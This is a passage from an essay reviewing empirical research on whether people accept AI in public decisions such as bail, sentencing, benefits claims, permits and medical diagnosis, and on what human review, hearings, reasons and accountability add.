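Later evidence from criminal courts only partly supports this. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found little sign that judges rely too much on the scores. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and in one sentencing study the scores' influence declined over time.

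The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a real court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. When they had the score, their decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but much of this agreement could be coincidence rather than reliance on the score. For example, if a tool recommends release in 80% of cases, and a judge who never looks at it releases 75% of defendants, the two will agree in 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of cases.

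The comparison with the control group is therefore more informative. Imai and Jiang's *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a preliminary analysis of the trial, found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions, with hints that it made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The judges did not rubber-stamp the recommendations, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analyses found no significant change in their error rates with the tool, for either gender or for any racial group.

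An official who overrides software's recommendations can add more errors than they correct. Suppose software recommends an outcome for 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An official catches 10 of these mistakes but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 new ones. The office now makes 59 errors instead of 50, although the 29 overrides in its records make the review look careful.

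Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe studies in which judges who overrode an algorithm sometimes improved on its decisions and sometimes made them worse. Among 62 judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked up relevant details such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, judges who departed from the algorithm's recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Green therefore seems right that a human reviewer is no guarantee against error or bias, although the usual explanation, blind trust in the machine, does not fit these judges.

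Risk scores are also an easy kind of AI advice to resist. The judge can read the file independently of the score, and may notice things in court that the tool has no data on. Most of the tools in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review used fairly simple statistics, and the review left out software that summarises documents or drafts rulings. A judge who receives a summary or a draft may see the case largely as the software presents it. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks ask how AI affects a judge's ability to notice the important facts of a case. They consider this ability arguably more basic than the freedom to decide.

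*Metis AI* (2026) describes a related difficulty with tasks that depend on practical judgement. To check whether the AI's recommendation is appropriate, the reviewer has to make the judgement again, after the system has presented it as finished. A quick review is therefore least useful for the hardest cases. AI advice can instead make people more attentive, as it did for the American child protection workers, but their algorithm did not write the file for them.

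### What formal authority is worth

Defenders of a human final say can reply that catching errors is only one reason to have it. A person with the authority to refuse can stop a system that suddenly produces absurd results, even if that person changes nothing in an ordinary week. Some decisions may also need an office-holder to take responsibility for them to be valid, however accurate the software is. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, recommends that regulators clarify what role the human should play and draw lessons from its examples of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. This is sensible advice, because a person assigned to stop a runaway system needs different powers and training from one assigned to check each file.

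Quebec's courts restrict judges' use of AI on the grounds that judging is the exclusive responsibility of judges. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes their guidelines, which they adopted after a newspaper reported that a judge's AI-written decision cited cases that did not exist. Judges may use AI to translate or correct text they have written and to find information in specified sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Lee, a lawyer, defends the guidelines by appealing to the constitutional right to an independent and impartial tribunal.

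The case behind the guidelines also illustrates the limits of formal authority. The Quebec judge had full power to reject the draft but issued it with the invented cases. The courts responded by allowing AI in the search for information but not from analysis onward, rather than simply reminding judges that the final decision was theirs.

No experiment seems to have measured how much people value a human's authority to overrule AI, separately from the work the human does. In the 2023 study, participants rated occasional human analysis 0.20 points above AI alone, but the human could override the algorithm and also did some of the analysis. Testing a procedure in which an official could overrule the AI but never looked at a case would separate the effect of the authority from that of the work. If people rated it as highly as occasional analysis, they would be valuing the authority itself. The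 experiment would also test how readily people accept nominal oversight.

The power to intervene in decisions can be more useful than having to sign every one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person "in the loop", whom the process needs to produce a result, and a person "on the loop", who stands outside the normal process but can prevent, change or override its results. On this account, only the person on the loop provides oversight proper. An official who must approve every output is in the loop, and provides no oversight if approval is routine.

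A benefits office could apply this by having officials analyse one claim in ten from scratch, choosing some at random and others because the software is unsure. At 40 minutes per analysis, 10,000 claims would take about 670 hours, roughly twice as long as spending two minutes on every claim. The office would learn how often the software is wrong, which it could hardly learn from quick approvals. Participants in 2023 found a similar arrangement, with occasional human analysis, about as fair as a human alone, so public support need not fall much. But nine claimants in ten would get a decision that nobody had looked at, and the school admissions results suggest that some people would mind.

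Green would go further and reverse the usual burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. The public could then judge that evidence instead of only whether a human is present. An agency could no longer point to a reviewer as its safeguard without showing how many of the software's mistakes that reviewer catches.

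## Would people accept AI at later stages if it were more accurate?

People may refuse AI the final decision simply because they expect it to make mistakes, in which case their resistance should fade as systems improve. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results cast some doubt on this, because their participants expected AI alone to predict about as well as a human and still found it less fair. But those participants had to guess the AI's accuracy. Other researchers have told people how accurate the AI is, so we can compare how much people value accuracy with how much they value human involvement.

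Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons for rejecting a machine's work. In Antoniou's model, a person approves a piece of work if

expected quality ≥ *c*,

where *c* is how much the person dislikes work from that kind of source. Expected quality depends partly on what the person already believes about machines or humans in general, and partly on information about the work itself. Good information makes the general beliefs matter less but leaves *c* unchanged. People who still prefer a human after learning that the machine is equally good must therefore object to something other than its errors.

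In Antoniou's own experiment, participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, after reading that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not favour the economists, so they showed no aversion to AI. But nobody's liberty or income depended on those answers. Antoniou also cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in which people relied more on an algorithm after learning how well it performed, though still less than its performance justified.

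### A rash and a photo booth

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on medical AI. In a preregistered conjoint experiment, 3,000 US adults imagined going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, where a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent chose one visit from each of six pairs. The table shows how much each feature of a visit changed its chance of being chosen.

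| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI about as good as a general practitioner (GP) | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +32.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
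| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

The article and the University of Michigan press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, both give the effect of a clinician as "18.4%". The correct unit is percentage points, because respondents chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. In relative terms, a clinician made respondents 45% more likely to choose a visit.

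Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on the starting point. The 32.5-point gain comes from replacing an AI that is worse than a GP with one that is better than a specialist, and few hospitals would knowingly buy an AI that is worse than a GP. If the AI already matches a GP, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points lost by removing the clinician. Adding the estimates gives 37.5 points for a GP-level AI with a clinician and 32.5 for a better-than-specialist AI without one. On these figures, respondents would tend to prefer the GP-level AI with a clinician, unless only the better AI had FDA approval.

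Such sums are reliable only if the features do not interact, so that a clinician adds 18.4 points however good the AI is. But 18.4 is an average that very different patterns could produce. Suppose a clinician added 40 points alongside an AI worse than a GP, because someone has to catch its mistakes, but 16 alongside one as good as a GP, 12 alongside one as good as a specialist and 5.6 alongside one better than a specialist. The average would still be 18.4, but the better-than-specialist AI on its own would beat the GP-level AI with a clinician by about 2.6 points.

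The published estimates average over the other features, so they can't show which pattern is right. Bracic and colleagues could probably find out from the answers they have already collected, because they varied performance and the clinician's presence independently. With about 9,000 visits at each performance level, they could estimate the clinician's effect at each one to within roughly two points.

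The experiment also does not show what respondents valued in the clinician. The description of each visit said only whether a clinician was present, not whether the clinician checked the diagnosis or chose the treatment. Someone with a rash may just want a person to answer questions. Because the AI gave only an initial diagnosis of a fairly mild condition, the results are better evidence about the analysis stage than about the final decision. Every visit involved AI, so respondents could not choose a doctor working alone.

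Respondents valued FDA approval even though the same description included the AI's performance. They may not have fully believed the performance claim without a regulator's approval. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients outside an experiment seldom learn how accurate a system is. A hospital that buys more accurate software may therefore gain little acceptance unless patients hear about the improvement from a source they trust.

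### Visas and parking permits

Accuracy outweighed human involvement by a much wider margin in a British experiment on public permits. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked members of an online panel in December 2019 to choose between systems for processing applications. All participants considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits based on location, which left officials little discretion, and half considered permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot.

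| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy 90% instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Cost per application £10 instead of £100 | +8 | +18 | +18 |
| Appeal possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |

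For visas, each extra percentage point of accuracy between 80% and 90% added about 0.8 percentage points of support, and the official's 75% share added 4. About five more correct decisions in every hundred would therefore make up for removing that share. For parking permits with little discretion, the same calculation gives about four. Accuracy also mattered more than the official's share when respondents rated how fair each system was.

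Horvath and colleagues did test whether the features interact. They expected people to mind an inaccurate or expensive system less if an official did more of the work, but found little sign of this. That makes the sums more credible than those for the rash, though the test was not very precise. For visas, the estimated interaction between 99% accuracy and a 75% human share was −2 points. The margin of error was about 4 points either way, which is as large as the whole effect of the human share, so the official might matter much less, or somewhat more, when the algorithm is nearly perfect.

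The wording probably made human involvement seem less important than it is. Every version began with "An administrator processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so respondents were never asked to accept a process without an official. It is also hard to picture an official making 25% or 75% of a decision. An office that removed its staff could need a much larger gain in accuracy than five points to keep the same support.

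The experiment also only weakly supports the idea that people favour AI where officials have wide discretion. For permits based on need, respondents seemed to slightly prefer officials making a quarter of the decision to officials making none of it. But this result was significant only at the 10% level, and a larger human share made no reliable difference, so respondents may not have had a clear preference.

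### When a person and a machine make the same errors

A more direct test is to give a human and an algorithm the same error rates and ask who should decide. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, did this with about 9,000 Americans. Respondents chose between decision-makers for either bail or bank loans, and some always chose between a human and an algorithm. In the bail version, respondents saw how often defendants committed crimes after a mistaken release, and how often the decision-maker wrongly jailed white and minority defendants.

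Respondents judged humans and algorithms by much the same standards, caring most about crime after release or unpaid loans. They gave little weight to equal treatment in itself. They valued eliminating a 20-point racial gap in wrongful jailing about as much as cutting the wrongful jailing rate for both groups by three points. Even after Bansak and Paulson accounted for performance, respondents still preferred humans on average, which in Antoniou's terms means they had a higher *c* for algorithms.

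The preference for a human judge varied a lot from person to person, and better performance could outweigh it. Each one-point drop in the crime rate raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 1.1 percentage points, so an algorithm would need a crime rate about ten points lower to offset an 11-point preference for a human judge. Some people would need no such advantage, like the Australians in the breast-screening study who cared mainly about accuracy.

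The stakes may also matter. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), 150 German students chose between a management consultant whose advice succeeded 60% of the time and a program whose advice succeeded 70% of the time. They earned €1 if the advice succeeded, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average. Overall, 24% chose the consultant. The share was 17% when the decision hardly affected the imaginary company and 31% when its survival was at risk.

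This difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the students were paid the same either way. If the difference is real, fear of error can't explain it, because the program had the same ten-point advantage in both versions. Someone who cared only about avoiding mistakes would have even more reason to choose the program when the company might fail. The other 76% of students did choose it, which suggests that clear figures persuade most people when the decision is about a company's affairs.

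Patients have been harder to persuade. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a study by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for one by a human provider. Most preferred the human even if that meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. That study predates today's chatbots, but in a more recent hospital survey by Busch and colleagues, most patients wanted physicians to have the final say over an equally accurate AI.

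### Tasks with a right answer

Accuracy has a clear meaning only if there is a right answer to compare a decision with. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. When the researchers made a task seem more objective, trust and use rose. They argue that people wrongly believe algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. Their evidence came from four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

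People may therefore accept software for adding up a claimant's wages but not for deciding whether hardship justifies an exception. This difference may partly explain why they resist AI at later stages, but a task's stage doesn't determine whether it has a right answer. Deciding who gets a parking permit is a final decision, yet it has a right answer if the rule is that everyone who lives on the street gets one. Summarising a family's circumstances has no single right answer, even though it comes much earlier.

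For many final decisions, such as how long a prison sentence should be, it is unclear what better accuracy would mean. Researchers can count how many released defendants reoffend, but that measures the prediction behind the decision, not whether five years was the right punishment. Horvath and colleagues' respondents read that 99% of the algorithm's decisions were correct, but not who had judged them. People may reasonably give such a figure less weight for a permit that depends on need, and accuracy did have a smaller effect for such permits than for visas.

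*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared managers' decisions that needed mechanical skills with others that needed human skills. For the mechanical ones, participants found an algorithm as fair and trustworthy as a human manager. They trusted the manager because of the manager's authority, and the algorithm because it seemed efficient and objective. For decisions that needed human skills, they rated the algorithm lower, much as Nagtegaal's Dutch employees did for complex decisions. Better accuracy would strengthen people's existing reasons for trusting an algorithm, but it would not give the algorithm a manager's authority.

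Newer evidence supports a version of this older work. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not require attention to what makes each person different. In medical diagnosis, for example, people doubt that AI can understand their particular situation. If this is right, patients might not want a doctor's software to decide even if it became more accurate than the doctor.

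However, according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, not the participants, rated the AI's capability and the need for personal treatment in each study. Coders who know that people dislike AI therapists may rate therapy as more personal, which would make the theory fit better than it should. A conjoint experiment that varied accuracy and personal treatment separately would avoid this problem.

### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

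Even very accurate systems make mistakes, and people seem to judge those mistakes harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched forecasts by a person or an algorithm and then chose which to rely on. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. They often avoided the algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat the human.

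*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) found the same harshness in two experiments with 1,199 Americans, but found that it depends on what people regard as normal. In the first experiment, participants read about a college that tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications. Whichever it tested missed 16 of the 30 students who later failed. Some participants read that the college and most other colleges had long used human officers, and the rest read that they had long used algorithms.

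| What participants said after reading about the errors | Human officers are the norm | Algorithms are the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the human's errors (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.60 |
| Seriousness of the algorithm's errors (1 to 6) | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| Would still recommend human officers after the human's errors | 55% | 18% |
| Would still recommend algorithms after the algorithm's errors | 11% | 19% |

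Ratings of seriousness combine how serious participants found the errors with how concerned they were about them. When algorithms were the norm, the gap in these ratings between the human and the algorithm shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, and the gap in recommendations disappeared. Most of the change came from participants judging the human more harshly, and they hardly became more lenient towards the algorithm. In the second experiment, on testing loudspeakers for faults, the gap in seriousness was also smaller when algorithms were the norm.

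Tariq and colleagues interpret this as a general bias against unusual methods. Participants may also have reasoned that a method 85% of colleges have adopted probably works. Either way, people may stop making allowances for human officials as AI becomes routine, without becoming much more forgiving of AI.

People may be more forgiving if they think a system can learn. In five paid studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more for financial or medical tasks when it was labeled as one that learns. Such a label would do more to reassure future applicants than to reassure someone the system has already refused by mistake.

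Because people react harshly to errors, they may also seem more tolerant of AI at early stages than they would be if they saw its mistakes there. A claimant will probably never find out that software ranked a medical report too low, but will notice a wrongful refusal. At the final stage, even a highly accurate system can make many visible mistakes. An office that decides 10,000 claims with 99% accuracy still gets 100 wrong, and news coverage of a few of those could shape opinion more than the 9,900 correct decisions.

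### What better AI would change

If fear of error is the main obstacle, acceptance should rise as people learn that AI has improved, and people should care less about having a human reviewer when the AI is very good. Some evidence supports the first prediction. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from two decades of consumer research, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged competence or performance. But these studies concern consumers, who can usually choose another product, unlike benefits claimants, who have only one office to deal with.

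Acceptance of AI in decisions such as hiring, medical diagnosis and releasing prisoners was lower in Switzerland after the release of ChatGPT than before it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to representative samples of about 1,500 people in early 2022 and again in mid-2023. Averaged over seven kinds of decision, the share who found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

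AI improved quickly between the two surveys, so better technology does not guarantee more acceptance. Accuracy could still explain acceptance, because people act on the accuracy they expect, and news about chatbots' mistakes may have lowered their expectations. Baumann and colleagues did not ask how often respondents thought the AI would be wrong. A yearly survey that asked this, along with whether people would accept the AI, could show whether acceptance follows expected accuracy.

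The accuracy explanation works well for choices between better and worse software, where effects were large in both the American and the British conjoint experiments. It works less well when people choose between software and a person. It cannot explain Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's result, or why Bansak and Paulson's respondents preferred a human with the same error rates. It also cannot explain why the German students turned to the less successful consultant more often when the company's survival was at stake, if that result holds up.

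## Do people want someone who listens, explains and answers for the decision?

Many people prefer a human decision-maker even when the machine's error rate is the same, so expected errors do not fully explain the preference. People may also want a hearing, reasons for the result, attention to their particular case, or someone who answers for the decision. These wishes concern different stages, so an office might be able to meet one of them and still use AI at the other stages. People care about other things too. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* sorted 3,697 written explanations of fairness ratings for automated decisions into four themes: the human element in decisions, flaws in the data, AI's effects on society, and the properties of AI itself.

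### John Smith loses three cases

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on the value of a hearing. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read about one of three cases involving John Smith. In the refund case, he goes to arbitration because a shop won't take back a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In the bail case, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he wants to stay out of jail until his trial because his family depends on his income. In the sentencing case, he robbed a bank with a gun, a frightened teller died of a heart attack, and he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter. John loses each time, with no refund, no bail and the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

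The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, each described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was easy to understand. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm assess his credibility and emotions. An understandable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted. The table shows average ratings of procedural fairness from 1 to 7.

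| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across the three cases, the human-AI fairness gap was 0.47 points. It seems to grow with the seriousness of the case, but the differences between cases could easily be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference is surprising, because checking a lens for a smudge seems a more natural job for a machine than weighing a man's guilt. Participants rated an algorithm that imposed fifteen years in prison as fairer than a human arbitrator who refused a refund. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it.

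### Can an AI judge with a hearing match a human judge without one?

In the first experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.31. The hearing seemed to raise the human judge's ratings more than the algorithm's, but the sample was too small to be sure, so the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm |
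|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing added 0.36 points for the human judge and 0.23 for the algorithm, and the difference between these gains could again be due to chance. Participants saw some value in a hearing even before an algorithm. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that courts could make up for the unpopularity of AI judges by adding such features, an approach they call "algorithmic offsetting".

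Even with a hearing, however, the algorithm scored 4.30, which was 0.29 points below a human judge without one. It caught up only when it offered both a hearing and an understandable decision and the human judge offered neither. If the gains simply add up, the algorithm would score about 4.43 in that comparison and the human about 4.42, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points. When both held a hearing, the human scored 0.65 points higher.

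Offsetting could therefore work where people currently get little from a human, such as when an official refuses an application without a hearing. A court that already holds hearings would seem less fair if it moved them to a machine. The experiment may also exaggerate the value of a hearing, because participants in the versions without one read exactly what John had missed, a reminder that few real applicants get.

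Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also used a mediation analysis to explain the gap in the bail case. Whether John would feel he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2% of the gap, whether the judge understood his perspective for 12%, the judge's thoroughness for 27%, and expected accuracy for 29%. A hearing can matter a lot to people and still explain little of the gap if they value it before either kind of judge. The accuracy figure is harder to reconcile with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, where accuracy explained almost none of the dislike of AI deciding alone. Both figures are uncertain because mediation analysis has the same weakness in both studies.

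One objection is that speaking to a machine may not count as a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts are distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to reasons, a person arguing a case to it isn't taking part, however fair the public finds the procedure. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia take this objection seriously and cite a 2017 study in which distracting, ungrammatical text cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75% to 7%. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this worry is weaker now. But a hearing also shows people that the community takes them seriously, and a computer may be unable to show that on anyone's behalf.

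The ratings can't settle this because participants had to trust the description of the hearing. The researchers warn that an authority could hold long hearings that never change a result. An office could check for this by running its software on the same files with and without the hearing transcripts and counting how many decisions change.

A hearing matters most during fact-finding, while the person can still add to the file. Before the software estimates her capacity for work, the claimant with the injured back needs to explain how long she can stand. The court surveys can't show how much people would mind losing this chance, because their questions covered searching for law and other information, not software that closes a claimant's file without asking her anything.

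### Reasons for a refusal

Giving reasons narrows the gap more reliably. In the working paper *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024; revised version published 2026), Henning and Langenbach showed 4,250 Germans three decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a business psychology graduate's application for a master's programme. Each decision came in a letter that either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

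The letters also gave one of five kinds of reason. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average, compared with a letter that gave none, and how much lower automated decisions still scored than human ones.

| Reason in the letter | Daycare example | Gain, human decision | Gain, automated decision | Remaining gap |
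|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | We cannot offer you a place | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty | We followed the applicable regulations | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance and date | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | You could have had an offer if you had considered centres farther away | +0.74 | +1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause | The centres you chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.21 | 0.19 |

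A reason specific to the case helped automated decisions more than human ones and cut the gap between them by about two-thirds. An automated decision with such a reason scored 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no reason, and about 0.24 higher than a human decision with an empty reason. Many people might therefore find a specific letter from a computer fairer than a vague one from an official.

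Specific reasons did not close the gap everywhere. For university admissions, it nearly disappeared, at 0.06 to 0.08 points. For the asylum seeker, it was about 0.2 and no longer statistically reliable. For daycare, it was still 0.26 when the letter stated the cause and 0.36 when it said what would have changed the result. Participants also found the second kind of daycare letter less fair, whether a human or a computer had decided. It may have sounded like blame, since the mother had asked for a place within walking distance and the letter told her to look farther away.

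The gain may be larger because readers assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the file, but need some evidence that a computer has. In the university case, an official's empty reason did as well as a specific one, which fits this account. The account is also consistent with *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, in which Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. A specific reason may therefore remove a disadvantage of AI that people had partly imagined.

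Henning and Langenbach point out that some jurisdictions, including Germany, make exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. An authority that uses such an exception saves itself work, but it leaves out reasons where they would most improve perceived fairness.

The reasons in this experiment were simple, however, such as a daycare centre being full. A benefits decision may depend on a score built from dozens of details, so many different changes could have produced another result, and the office has to choose which one to mention. It could pick a reason that sounds specific but had little to do with the decision, and applicants couldn't tell. They read the reasons at the implementation stage, when the letter arrives, but the office can give honest ones only if its software recorded them during the analysis.

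### Attention to the particular case

Specific reasons may also reassure people that the office considered their own circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied the worry that AI overlooks such circumstances, called uniqueness neglect, in a series of medical studies. People who considered themselves more unique resisted medical AI more. This worry no longer increased resistance when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

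Psychologists have argued about how strong this resistance is. In three of the studies, participants rated their preference between a human provider and a second provider, which was either another human or a computer. A score of 4 meant no preference, and higher scores favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 whenever the computer performed better. Participants preferred the better computer, though less strongly than they preferred a better human.

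Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that price and performance can outweigh. In their conjoint study, whether the provider was human or automated mattered slightly more than accuracy, but accuracy varied only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range would have given it more weight. Preferences also varied widely, with scores for an automated provider averaging −30 and a standard deviation of 52. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants favoured the automated provider at the same accuracy and price.

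The finding about care for somebody else matters for most of the fairness experiments, because their participants judged strangers like John Smith. If people worry about uniqueness mainly in their own case, these experiments underestimate the worry. This could help explain why Yalcin and colleagues' participants were so unwilling to bring their own divorce before an algorithm. In that case, uniqueness neglect also can't fully explain why people see algorithms as less fair, since they rated the algorithm as less fair to John Smith too.

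This concern applies most directly to analysis, where software compares one person with patterns from many others. A claimant may accept that the program adds up her wages correctly but doubt that its estimate of how many hours she can work accounts for her bad back. She may be wrong, because a program can take in details that a hurried official would skip. But an office can't assume that people will believe the program does this just because it uses a lot of data.

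### Decisions that seem to need a mind

Some people may object to a machine deciding certain questions at all, however well it knows the case. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked North Americans how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make decisions that affect people's lives or liberty. The table shows some of the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

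| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky operation on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same operation, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants objected to the machine even when its decision was a complete success, so they were not just worried about a bad result. Bigman and Gray trace the objection to how people perceive minds. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) defines the two dimensions psychologists use as agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, far below the human parole committee on both. These ratings statistically explained part of the difference in acceptability.

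The parole comparison was slightly uneven because the committee included legal and mental health experts and community representatives. Participants may have valued its expertise or its link to the public as well as its members' ability to feel. In some of the other studies, participants read that the machine totally lacked compassion. Participants still objected when the researchers removed this wording, which makes the overall result more credible.

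Bigman and Gray tested whether people would find the medical computer more acceptable if it seemed more emotional. They gave it an expressive voice and had it say that it could feel emotions. Its rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability hardly changed, rising from 2.29 to 2.43, which suggests that a lack of feeling is not the main problem. The researchers suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people. A court would probably gain little by making its software sound sympathetic.

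As in the surveys of patients, most people accepted the computer as an adviser but not as the one making the final decision. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's operation, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone.

Better performance also helped, but only when participants directly compared a doctor with a computer. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer succeeded 95% of the time. When other participants rated just one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no reliable difference to how acceptable they found it, even though they also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average.

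The disagreement about accuracy may arise partly because people in conjoint experiments see two sets of figures side by side. Accuracy has large effects in that setting, but someone who receives a decision from a benefits office usually sees only one procedure and has nothing to compare it with. Conjoint results may therefore overstate how much a more accurate system would reassure actual claimants.

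Later work suggests that people also object to how they expect machines to reason. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people on AI that gives moral advice. Participants expected such AI to be more utilitarian than humans, meaning more inclined to judge an action by its total benefits and harms. They also distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. If people object to the reasoning itself, some of their resistance could extend to the recommendation stage. Software that recommended denying one patient treatment to save two others might lose people's trust even if a doctor made the final decision.

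### Someone to answer for the result

People who think a machine has little agency also have reason to want somebody else to take responsibility for what it does. Whoever is accountable must explain and justify a decision to others who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Software can supply an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out.

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system calculated their welfare payment and that staff at the social security office confirmed the amount. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes (the AI system, company developers or the officials who operated it) and who would hold them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated fairness, acceptance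 and trust from 1 to 7.

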